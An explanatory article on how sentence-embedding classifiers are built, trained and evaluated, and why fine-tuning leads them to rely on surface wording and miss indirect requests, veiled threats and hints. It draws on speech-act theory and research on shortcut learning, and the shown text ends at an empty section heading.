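# Why fine-tuned sentence-embedding classifiers learn surface wording and miss indirect speech acts

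## How a sentence-embedding classifier works

A sentence-embedding classifier labels texts in two steps. First, a neural network called the sentence encoder turns each text into a sentence embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length. Then a much smaller model, the classifier head, predicts a label from that embedding. Developers use these classifiers to sort reviews by sentiment or questions by topic, and researchers have also trained them to find hate speech, abuse and threats.

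In *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025) fine-tuned a sentence encoder, which means they trained it further on labelled examples, to score online chats for signs that an adult was grooming a child. Its errors were largest on the highest-risk passages. They argue that fine-tuning teaches a model to associate surface wording with labels, a shortcut that works on data like the training set but fails elsewhere, and that the model therefore misses indirect speech acts, in which a speaker makes a request or threat with a sentence that literally does something else. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025), a companion study, makes the same argument about models that sort passages into risk levels.

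Someone who wants quiet can tell a neighbour "Please turn the music down" or "I have an exam at eight tomorrow." Both can be requests for less noise, but the second has no "please", no instruction and no mention of music. A classifier that detects requests by their usual vocabulary would catch the first sentence and miss the second. Whether and why real classifiers do this depends on how they turn a sentence's words into a label.

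### From message to label

The encoder first splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. BERT, the 2018 language model that many sentence encoders build on, has 12 layers in its base version and 24 in its large version. In each layer, a mechanism called attention recomputes every token's vector using information from the other tokens, so the vector for "exam" in "I have an exam at eight tomorrow" differs from the one in "the exam was easy".

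At this point there is still one vector per token, and messages vary in length. Pooling reduces them to a single vector. The standard method is mean pooling, which simply averages them:

$$h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. Take a message of three tokens with the invented vectors (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 3). The first numbers average to 1 and the second numbers to 2, so the embedding is (1, 2). Real embeddings work the same way with hundreds of numbers or more.

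Averaging loses information, since three tokens all at (1, 2) would produce the same embedding as the three above. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in practice, using a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two texts have similar averages but differently spread token vectors. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, plain BERT scored 0.396 on average, and GTE-base, a sentence encoder built from BERT, scored 0.018. Most encoders scored lower than the models they were built from, though one popular encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, scored higher. Pooling therefore seems to be a smaller problem than the arithmetic suggests, at least for encyclopedia prose, which differs greatly from chat.

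The head comes last. For a yes-or-no label it is usually logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, describe as a weighted sum squeezed into a probability:

$$\hat y = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the head has weights $w$ = (−0.5, 1) and a bias $b$ of −0.5. For the embedding (1, 2), the sum is −0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73. That is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the message gets the label "request". With more than two labels, the head has one set of weights per label, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1. The head receives only the embedding, so two messages with the same embedding get the same label even if their words differ.

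This process is fast, which matters to a platform that has to check every message. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) ran an encoder with half a billion parameters on a single A100 graphics processor. It processed 641 texts per second, each 128 tokens long, or roughly 55 million texts a day. A platform could instead prompt a large language model with each message. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025) contrasted the ongoing cost of using a proprietary model this way with the one-time cost of building a training set for a small classifier.

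### Training on pairs of sentences

BERT learned by filling in missing words, and this alone does not produce good sentence embeddings. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested this by comparing human ratings of how similar two sentences are with the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Across seven datasets, averaged BERT vectors reached a correlation of 54.8 with the human ratings, where 100 is perfect. Averaged vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, reached 61.3.

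Their remedy was to train on pairs. Two copies of BERT with identical weights encode the two sentences separately, giving embeddings $u$ and $v$. A temporary head then predicts how the sentences are related from $u$, $v$ and the difference between them:

$$\text{softmax}(W(u, v, |u-v|))$$

The training data were about a million sentence pairs, each with one of three labels: the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. To predict these labels well, the encoder has to place sentences so that their positions reflect how they are related. After training, the temporary head is removed and only the encoder is kept. The correlation with human ratings rose to 74.9. Sentence-BERT also needs much less computing to find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences. It encodes each sentence once and finishes in about 5 seconds, while BERT has to process nearly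 50 million pairs, which takes about 65 hours.

Most successors use a contrastive loss instead. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, write it as follows for sentence $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\text{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the embedding of the sentence, $h_i^+$ is its partner's embedding, and sim is cosine similarity. In effect, the model has to pick the sentence's partner from $N$ candidates. The loss is small when the sentence is much closer to its own partner than to the other sentences' partners, so training pulls partners together and pushes everything else in the batch apart. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ makes small differences in similarity count for more. If a sentence has similarity 0.8 to its partner and 0.6 to the only other candidate, the loss is about 0.60 at a temperature of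 1 and 0.13 at a temperature of 0.1.

The encoder learns different things depending on where the partners come from. In one version of SimCSE, the partner is the same sentence, encoded with a different random part of the network switched off. In the other, the partner is a sentence that follows from the first, and a contradicting sentence serves as a "hard negative", a wrong answer that is difficult to rule out. Adding the hard negatives raised the correlation with human ratings on one benchmark from 84.9 to 86.2.

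Okada and colleagues describe the current two-stage method, which trains an encoder first on a very large collection of loosely matched pairs and then on a smaller labelled set with hard negatives. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) adds a third stage that mixes several tasks, including classification. Many recent encoders also start from a large generative language model, whereas Sentence-BERT started from BERT.

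The training pairs therefore determine which sentences the model places close together. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Text Embeddings Should Capture Implicit Semantics, Not Just Surface Meaning*, list three main sources of labelled pairs: similarity ratings, entailment data, and search queries matched with relevant documents. All three are unlikely to pair a statement about an exam tomorrow with a request for quiet.

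### Three ways to make a classifier

The cheapest way to turn an encoder into a classifier is a linear probe. The developer leaves the encoder unchanged, computes embeddings for the labelled examples and trains only the head. The usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss, which for two labels is

$$L = -[\,y \log \hat y + (1-y)\log(1-\hat y)\,]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the message really is a request and 0 if it is not. In words, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The earlier message, with $\hat y$ = 0.73, costs 0.31 if it is a request and 1.31 if it isn't. Training nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the error $(\hat y - y)$ times the matching number in the embedding.

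Full fine-tuning uses the same loss but also passes the corrections back through the pooling step into the encoder, which changes the embeddings. Pair training then provides only the encoder's starting weights. Cross-entropy has no term that keeps related sentences close together, and it falls with any change to the encoder that makes the training labels easier to predict. Bihani and colleagues trained their model in much the same way, but their head produced a risk score and the loss was the squared error of that score.

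Fine-tuning usually improves accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) compared probing with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, over 11 datasets of mostly sentiment and topic labels. A probe on the last layer averaged 87.2% accuracy with 512 training examples and 91.3% with up to 8,192, while full fine-tuning averaged 93.2% and 94.7%. Part of the gap arose because the simple probe used so little of the encoder. A probe that drew on 12 layers and 16 prompts came within a point of fine-tuning on these datasets, though it did less well on six others. Because the two methods leave the encoder in different states, *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a research practicum, cautions that results from frozen embeddings do not establish how a fine-tuned model behaves.

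Few-shot contrastive fine-tuning suits developers who have only a handful of labelled examples. Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, introduced the best-known version, SetFit, which has two steps. It first makes pairs out of the labelled examples. Two texts with the same label get a target similarity of 1, two with different labels get 0, and training adjusts the encoder until the cosine similarities approach the targets:

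$$L_{\text{pair}} = (\cos(u,v) - t)^2$$

where $t$ is the target. Pairing makes a small dataset go further, since 16 labelled messages contain 120 distinct pairs. In the second step SetFit encodes the original examples with the adjusted encoder and fits a logistic regression head to the results.

With 8 examples per label, SetFit averaged 62.3 across five datasets, against 43.0 for full fine-tuning of a model three times its size. With 64 examples per label, the lead shrank to 5.6 points (75.3 against 69.7). In *Signals and Queries* (2026), however, with 20 examples per classifier, SetFit did no better than a linear probe, which trains a logistic head on the same encoder and leaves the encoder unchanged.

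SetFit retrains the encoder to treat two texts as related if they share a label. If the neighbour's hint and the direct request are both labelled as requests in the training set, SetFit can move their embeddings closer together. But if all the training requests are direct, the encoder gets no training on where to place the hint.

### Measuring the result

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is a poor guide when the interesting class is rare. Suppose 50 messages in 1,000 are threats. A classifier that never flags anything is 95% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore report two other measures. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are threats, and recall is the share of real threats that the classifier flags. F1 combines them:

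$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A classifier that flags 40 of the 1,000 messages, 30 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In this example the harmless messages have an F1 of 0.98 and the macro F1 is 0.83. The classifier that flags nothing has a macro F1 of 0.49. These scores treat all threats alike, so they would be the same whether the 20 missed threats were a random sample of the 50 or every threat phrased as a hint.

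Comparing the encoder with a bag-of-words baseline gives some idea of what the encoder contributes. The baseline counts the words in a text, ignoring their order and context, and feeds the counts to a simple classifier such as logistic regression. It gives "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" identical counts. A UMass course recommends trying this baseline first on a new task. If an encoder that needs more compute scores only slightly higher, then either word counts are enough for that test or the encoder has added little to them.

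The choice of test data matters at least as much. In an in-dataset test, researchers split one collection at random into training and test sets, so both sets share topics, time period and annotators' habits. In a cross-dataset test, they train the classifier on one collection and test it on another that was gathered differently.

Changing the topic alone can sharply lower a model's score. Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT to judge whether two arguments about gun control, gay marriage or the death penalty make the same point. When all three topics appeared in training, its correlation with human judgments was 74.1. When they trained it on two topics and tested it on the third, the correlation fell to 50.7. BERT's correlation fell less, from 74.8 to 57.2. BERT processes both arguments together and can compare them word by word.

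## What an indirect speech act is

A classifier for threats or requests has to predict what someone did by uttering a sentence, which the sentence alone may not determine. Since the 1950s, philosophers of language have studied the difference between what a sentence means and what a speaker does by uttering it. Their distinctions help separate the hints a classifier could learn to recognise from those it has little chance of catching.

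### Words, acts and effects

The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), distinguished three things that a speaker does at once. The locutionary act is uttering a meaningful sentence. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering it, such as warning, promising or requesting. The perlocutionary act is affecting the hearer, such as by frightening or persuading them. "Speech act" now usually means the illocutionary act.

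The *Speech Acts* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future". A manager who says this could be making a prediction, giving an order or issuing a threat. The words and their literal meaning are the same in each case, and only what Austin called the force differs. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share the idea of the door being shut, but the first is a question, the second an order and the third an assertion. A reader can tell the force of these three sentences from their grammar, but not the force of the sentence about punctuality.

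The word "hereby" helps distinguish speech acts from their effects. You can urge someone by saying "I hereby urge you to shut the door", but you can't persuade anyone by saying "I hereby persuade you". The act doesn't depend on the effect, so a threat that fails to frighten is still a threat, and an innocent remark that happens to frighten someone isn't one.

Insulting is not a speech act on this strict test either, and the Stanford entry excludes it along with convincing. *DRInQ* (2026) varies the context around a question to change what the speaker means by it. It uses a looser scheme in which a question can insult, warn or invite. The looser usage suits abuse classification because abuse includes insults as well as threats.

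### How a hearer works out a refusal

The standard account of indirectness comes from *Indirect speech acts* (Searle, 1979; first published in 1975). In an indirect speech act, the speaker means what they literally say and also something more. Someone who says "I want you to do it" states a wish, but mainly makes a request. The request is the primary act, and the statement is the secondary act by which the speaker performs it.

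In Searle's best-known example, one student suggests going to the movies that night, and another replies, "I have to study for an exam." The reply is a statement about studying and also a refusal, although no word in it means "no". Searle reconstructed the first student's reasoning in ten steps, which run roughly as follows.

| Step | What the hearer works out | What the step relies on |
|---|---|---|
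| 1 | I made a suggestion, and my friend replied with a statement about an exam. | The previous turn |
| 2 | My friend is cooperating in the conversation, so the reply should be relevant. | An assumption of cooperation |
| 3 | A relevant reply would accept, refuse, suggest something else or discuss the idea. | Knowledge of how suggestions work |
| 4 | Taken literally, the reply does none of these. | Steps 1 and 3 |
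| 5 | My friend therefore probably means more than the literal statement. | Steps 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Studying for an exam takes up much of an evening, and so does going to the movies. | Shared knowledge of the world |
| 7 | My friend probably can't do both tonight. | Step 6 |
| 8 | People can accept a suggestion only if they are able to carry it out. | Knowledge of how suggestions work |
| 9 | The reply implies that my friend probably can't accept. | Steps 1, 7 and 8 |
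| 10 | My friend is probably refusing. | Steps 5 and 9 |

The first five steps establish that the speaker means something beyond the literal statement, and the other five establish what that meaning is. Real hearers do this in an instant and rarely notice. The hearer's conclusion is only probable, since the friend could go on to say "but I'll come anyway".

The assumption in step 2 comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a conversation expect each other's contributions to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the exchange requires (Grice, 1975). When a remark seems to fall short, the hearer looks for a further meaning that would make it fit. Grice called such a meaning a conversational implicature. A speaker can be cooperative in this sense without being helpful or agreeable, as in the refusal.

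Step 1 causes the most trouble for a classifier, because a classifier that receives one message at a time does not receive the suggestion about the movies. Without that context, the sentence about the exam could be a request for quiet, said to a neighbour who is playing loud music, or it may be no more than information for a parent who asks about the week ahead. An encoder may have learned some of what step 6 needs, since general facts about exams and evenings appear all over the text that encoders train on.

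### Conventional forms and one-off hints

Many indirect acts are much easier to interpret. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about someone's abilities, but at a dinner table almost everyone hears a request. English has other conventional forms like this, including "Would you mind…?" and "Might I suggest…?"

In Searle's account, the sentences used to make indirect requests are closely related to the conditions for a successful request. A request makes sense only if the hearer can do the thing, and it is sincere only if the speaker wants it done. A speaker can make a request indirectly by asking about the hearer's ability ("Can you…?") or by stating the wish ("I want you to…").

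Hints that a speaker makes up for the occasion are at the other end. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026), a study of indirect speech acts in visual scenes, grades requests by how much the hearer has to infer. "Open the window" is direct, and "Can you open the window?" is conventionally indirect. "I wish we had some fresh air" is a strong hint, which takes one step of inference. "The air feels stuffy" is a mild hint, which takes two or more. The conventional form keeps the words "open" and "window" from the direct request, but neither hint contains either word.

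It isn't always clear whether a hint is a request. According to the Stanford entry, the speaker must intend the hearer to recognise the request, and the hearer must have a realistic chance of doing so. Someone who remarks on the fine weather while privately hoping someone will pass the salt has not asked for it. Asking a smoker "Do you intend to quit?" may suggest quitting or only express a hope.

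The philosopher Rod Bertolet goes further and argues that every supposed indirect act is just a sign of what the speaker wants or hopes, not a second act. McGowan and colleagues replied with three conditions under which the question to the smoker does count as a suggestion, and Bertolet rejected them as insufficient. The dispute matters for training data because two careful annotators could agree on everything the speaker of "The air feels stuffy" wants and still disagree on whether to label the sentence a request. Some apparent classifier errors on mild hints may therefore be disagreements about the label.

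### Do conventional forms need any inference?

Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argue that hearers don't need Searle's ten steps to understand "Can you pass the salt?" In a 2016 summary of their book *Imagination and Convention* in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy, they claim that English gives the sentence "Can I have the French toast please?" two meanings. The first is just the question of whether the speaker can have the toast. The second adds a preference that the speaker should have it if the answer is yes. The hearer chooses between them much as one chooses between two senses of a word. Lepore and Stone compare the rule involved to the one that lets English speakers use an animal's name for its meat, with exceptions such as "beef" and "pork".

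Part of their evidence is that other grammatical rules depend on the indirect meaning. For example, "Can you pass the salt, please?" can only be a request, although it has the form of a question about ability. If hearers worked out the request only after understanding the sentence, it would be odd for "please", a word inside the sentence, to depend on that request.

*On Imagination and Convention* (2017) contrasts this with Grice's explanation, in which hearers reason their way to such meanings and knowledge of the language plays only a modest part. The book's reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes one position in between, accepting that English speakers now have a convention of making requests with sentences like "Can you play Chopin's E minor prelude?" but denying that this convention gives the sentence a second meaning.

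*Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts* (Simons and Zollman, 2019) also analyses English indirect requests in terms of convention, building on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of convention. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish proposed instead that a practice becomes standardised once it is common enough. Hearers could still reason their way to the speaker's intention, but they have learned to recognise it without that reasoning. In the same journal issue as Lepore and Stone, Daniel Harris grants that Lepore and Stone may be right about many of their examples, but he denies that this makes communication as a whole a matter of convention, because people also communicate by wholly unconventional means.

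All of these views allow that "Can you…?" regularly accompanies requests in English. Whichever view is correct, a classifier with enough labelled examples should be able to learn the conventional forms from wording alone. It should still make some mistakes, since a friend who asks "Can you play the Chopin prelude?" may only want to know how the piano lessons are going.

One-off hints have no such regular wording, and for these Lepore and Stone's theory helps a single-message classifier little more than Searle's does. They hold that linguistic rules also connect sentences across a conversation, including when a speaker reacts indirectly to what came before. A rule about how replies attach to suggestions might then make the exam reply count as a refusal, but applying it requires the suggestion, which the classifier isn't given. The classifier could still learn a hint that recurs often in the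 training data, such as a complaint about stuffy air, but hints with new wording remain difficult.

### Why people veil threats and bribes

People may hint about windows and music out of politeness, but extortionists hint for other reasons. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, argue that indirectness lets a speaker make a risky proposal and deny it afterwards.

Their main example is a driver who has run a red light and is thinking of bribing the police officer. If the driver says nothing, the officer writes a ticket, whether corrupt or honest. If the driver openly offers $50, a corrupt officer accepts it and an honest one arrests the driver. If the driver makes a vague remark about taking care of it here, a corrupt officer lets the driver go, and an honest one just writes the ticket because the remark wouldn't prove bribery in court.

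Let $q$ be the share of honest officers, and let the bribe cost $c_0$, the ticket $c_1$ and an arrest $c_2$, in increasing order. The driver's expected cost is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{silence:} &\quad c_1\\
\text{hint:} &\quad q\,c_1 + (1-q)\,c_0\\
\text{open offer:} &\quad q\,c_2 + (1-q)\,c_0
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose half the officers are honest, and the costs are $50, $200 and $5,000. Silence then costs $200, while on average a hint costs $125 and an open offer costs $2,525. Hinting beats silence as long as some officers are corrupt, and it beats an open offer as long as some are honest.

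The result depends on honest officers needing a more direct remark than corrupt officers do before they act. If both kinds responded identically, and in proportion to how direct the remark was, a hint would never be the best choice. The driver should then offer openly if the share of honest officers is below $(c_1-c_0)/(c_2-c_0)$, which is about 3% here, and otherwise stay silent. Pinker and colleagues think the two kinds do differ, because honest drivers sometimes make the same remarks innocently, so an officer who arrested everyone who made them would sometimes arrest the wrong person, which could have serious consequences.

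This limits what any classifier can do with the words alone. If 100 drivers make the same remark and 30 of them mean it as a bribe, the best estimate a classifier can make from the remark alone is a probability of 0.3 for each driver. With a fixed threshold, it will flag all 100 or none. A platform that removes messages faces a choice like the honest officer's, because lowering the threshold catches more veiled threats but also penalises more innocent people.

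The same reasoning applies when no police are involved. Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for indirect speech*, point out that everyday requests can carry emotional penalties instead of legal ones. Pinker and colleagues describe a restaurant critic assigned to bribe his way to a table. He was so anxious about being refused that he resorted to lines like "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation."

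Some hints, however, are obvious to almost any adult, such as an invitation to come up and see someone's etchings. Pinker and colleagues suggest several reasons why people still use them, and one is that a hint makes sense only in context. The hearer knows what led up to it and can see the speaker's face. An eavesdropper may lack this context, but would understand an open proposition without it. A threat can therefore be obvious to its target and deniable to everyone else. A classifier that processes isolated messages has even less context than most eavesdroppers.

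Pinker and colleagues present the driver as a problem for this and other theories based on cooperation, because the driver is trying to frustrate the honest officer. Marilynn Johnson, in the same issue of the Croatian Journal of Philosophy, replies that this misrepresents what Grice meant by cooperation, and that the driver has two intentions, each aimed at a different audience. Johnson's account fits Searle's derivation better, since even an extortionist relies on the victim to assume the remark has a point and look for it.

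### Other ways to hide a meaning

Indirect speech acts are easy to confuse with other kinds of language that leave something unsaid. *ZenGen* (2026), a project on social reasoning in language models, includes irony, sarcasm, euphemism and metaphor in indirect speech act recognition. Implicit hate speech is an even broader category because it covers any text that disparages a protected group without openly hateful words. These kinds of language leave different things unsaid, so a classifier would need different help with each.

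Coded wording hides what a word means, but the speech act can still be direct. If a couple have agreed that "pineapple" means "leave the party", then "Let's pineapple" is a direct suggestion. Anyone who knows the code understands it without further reasoning, and a classifier would mainly need to learn the vocabulary. When someone answers an invitation with "I have to study for an exam", knowing what the words mean is not enough to recognize the reply as a refusal.

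A euphemism replaces a harsh expression with a milder one that most people know. An employer who says "We're letting you go" dismisses the employee directly. Because such euphemisms are common and fairly stable, a classifier can learn them much as it learns "Can you…?" A misspelled request such as "Trun the music down" is also as direct as the correctly spelled version, though the encoder may receive different tokens.

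Sarcasm differs from an indirect act because the sarcastic speaker doesn't mean the literal sentence. Someone who says "Lovely parking" to a driver who has blocked the pavement doesn't think the parking is lovely. In Searle's examples of indirect acts, the speaker means the literal sentence too, so the student who turns down an invitation by saying "I have to study for an exam" does have to study.

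An implied stereotype is an unstated claim about a group. "He's from the village, but he reads a lot" suggests that people from the village don't usually read much. Both the stated and the unstated parts are assertions, so the hearer has to recover a belief, and there may be no hidden request or threat.

One message can combine several of these, such as a veiled threat that also contains a coded word. A classifier might score low on implicit hate speech because of unfamiliar code words or unstated stereotypes, and the score would then be weak evidence about how it handles indirect acts. To identify the cause, researchers have to label indirectness separately, as *Read the Room, Read the Image* does for requests.

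### The friend and the extortionist

One example Pinker and colleagues give is the stock threat to a shopkeeper, in which the speaker compliments the store and then adds, "Would be a real shame if something happened to it."

An old friend might say this on the evening before a storm. The friend likes the shop and would be sorry to see it damaged. The remark may still be an indirect speech act, such as advice to put up the shutters, but it is not a threat.

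If the speaker is instead a stranger who collects money from the other shops on the street, the shopkeeper wonders why a stranger would mention damage to the shop, remembers what happened to a neighbour who refused to pay, and concludes that the stranger is demanding money and threatening to cause the damage if the shopkeeper doesn't pay. Every word has its ordinary meaning, and the threat doesn't depend on coded wording or misspelling.

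Sarcasm is harder to rule out, since the stranger may not think the damage would be a shame. But an insincere statement is still a statement, just as an insincere promise is still a promise, and the stranger can later insist that they meant exactly what they said. The remark is therefore closer to an indirect act than to sarcasm, although the boundary is not sharp.

The friend's remark and the extortionist's are word for word the same. A classifier that receives only the text computes the same embedding for both and gives them the same label, so it must be wrong about one. Films have made the line so familiar that it is nearly a conventional form, so a classifier could learn it from enough examples and catch the extortionist, but it would then flag the friend too.

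Whether a message contains openly harmful words and whether its sender performs a harmful act are therefore separate matters, which gives four combinations:

| | Harmful act | No harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| **Openly harmful words** | A direct threat in violent language | A news report that quotes the threat |
| **No openly harmful words** | The extortionist's remark, or a direct insult in coded wording | The friend's remark |

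A classifier that flagged only openly harmful words would be right about the direct threat and the friend, but it would flag the news report and miss the extortionist. Suppose a test set of 1,000 messages has 45 direct threats, 5 veiled ones, 10 harmless messages that quote violent language and 940 ordinary messages. The classifier would flag the 45 direct threats and the 10 harmless quotations and miss all 5 veiled threats, but it would still reach an F1 of 0.86 on threats.

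## What a shortcut is and why training prefers it

The rule that flags only openly harmful words reached an F1 of 0.86 when 5 of the 50 threats in the test set were veiled. On a forum where people are more careful and 25 of the 50 threats are veiled, the same rule's F1 would fall to 0.59.

Such a rule is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. The paper sorts rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut passes both tests and fails only when new examples differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on those examples too.

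"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to judge by position, and its accuracy dropped to chance on pictures where position no longer matched shape. Nothing in the training pictures showed that people wanted it to judge by shape. The model's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same operations everywhere in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

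Testing on examples from the same dataset can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because both pass. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help much. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal marker on the scan, and to base its prediction on how common pneumonia was there. More scans from the same hospitals would not have corrected this, because the shortcut would have worked on them too.

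### When a telltale word is real evidence

Unlike the position of a star, violent words have a lot to do with threats. In the original test set, 45 of the 55 messages with violent words are threats (82%), compared with 5 of the other 945 (0.5%). A classifier that ignored these words would lose the best evidence available, so it may seem wrong to call the rule a shortcut.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position on this. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which usually signals praise in a film review but can also follow a negation or be sarcastic. A competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone. They therefore define a class of tasks in which no single feature favours either label:

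$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

All the information in such a task lies in how the features combine. Real datasets depart from this, and Gardner and colleagues model the departure as selective rejection. Start with reviews in which "amazing" is equally common under both labels. Whoever collects the data rejects a negative review containing the word with probability $r$ and draws another review instead. Among the collected reviews that contain "amazing", the share of positive ones is then

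$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r$ = 0.5, this share is two thirds. Collecting more reviews in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't bring the share back to one half.

Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on the word "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately, but they object to it when the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that words predict labels even when nobody has selected the data. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and one in ten reviews of each kind uses a negation, as in "the pizza wasn't disappointing" or "the pizza wasn't delicious". Then 90% of the sentences with a positive adjective are positive. The adjective would carry no information only under special conditions, such as half of the reviews of each kind using negation. A natural collection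 of text is unlikely to meet such conditions for every word.

Eisenstein asks how changing a word affects the label. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" can reverse it. The correlation with "pizza" should be removed, since it would disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza. No statistic computed from the labels alone can separate the two cases, so someone has to know which words the label should depend on.

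Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that removing every word's correlation with the label would not work. They give a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with each label. A model could still memorise the pairs, and it would then get "not very good" wrong because the phrase contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would fix this, but balancing ever longer combinations eventually leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that a word's usual meaning is worth learning, because texts leave out much of their context and readers have to assume the most probable one. When there is too little context to decide, they suggest that the model abstain or ask the user.

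By Eisenstein's test, a violent or insulting word is much more like "amazing" than "pizza", so a classifier should learn that it makes a threat or an insult more likely. The word becomes a shortcut only when the classifier gives it too much weight relative to the rest of the message. The classifier then passes the extortionist's remark as harmless because it contains no such word, and flags the news report because it does.

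### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that how much weight a model gives a feature depends on both the feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its availability, meaning how easily the model can extract and use it. The two are hard to separate in real data, so the researchers built artificial datasets in which they could set each one independently.

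Every example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$. Each number comes from a bell curve centred on $\mu$ for positive examples and on $-\mu$ for negative ones, so its sign usually matches the label. The predictivity $\rho$ is the probability that it does:

$$\rho = \Pr(y = \text{sign}(z))$$

A larger $\mu$ means higher predictivity. In the main setting, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 ($\mu$ about 1.28) and the shortcut has 0.85 ($\mu$ about 1.04).

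The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers that mixes them:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1, and each $\alpha$ is an amplification factor. Hermann and colleagues set $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ to 64. This makes the shortcut take up far more of the input but no more reliable, since a classifier could divide out the amplification. The best possible classifier for this setting gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut.

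Hermann and colleagues tested trained networks on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. They measured how closely a network's decisions followed the sign of the shortcut rather than the sign of the core feature, then subtracted the same measure for the best classifier to get the network's shortcut bias. At a ratio of 64, the networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did, and adding layers increased the bias.

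Hermann and colleagues also tested the effect of nonlinear units, whose output is not proportional to their input. One example is the ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero. On data where both features had a predictivity of 0.9 and the amplification ratio was 32, networks with nonlinear units had a larger shortcut bias than networks without them. Linear models were relatively unbiased across their experiments.

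Their mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer points the same way. In a linear network, availability has no effect on how much the output depends on each feature. A ReLU network is biased towards the more available feature whenever

$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c$$

If the two features are equally predictive, any advantage in availability is enough for training to favor the shortcut. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the shortcut needs an amplification ratio of only about 1.24. The derivation assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together and uses an approximation of the network, so this number is not a practical threshold.

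The experiments used pictures as well as lists of numbers. When the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, a standard image network relied too much on the colour of the larger shape. Shrinking the background in photographs of birds helped another network recognise birds in front of a misleading background.

Hermann and colleagues didn't test text, so applying their result to a sentence classifier takes some guesswork. An insulting word has its own token or tokens, and therefore its own vectors from the start, whereas the encoder has to assemble the meaning of a veiled threat from several ordinary words. The insult is therefore probably the more available feature, even when the two are equally predictive. Full fine-tuning changes a deep nonlinear network, so it should be more prone to this bias than a linear probe. A probe could still be biased toward wording because of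 the embeddings it uses.

### The pull of the majority

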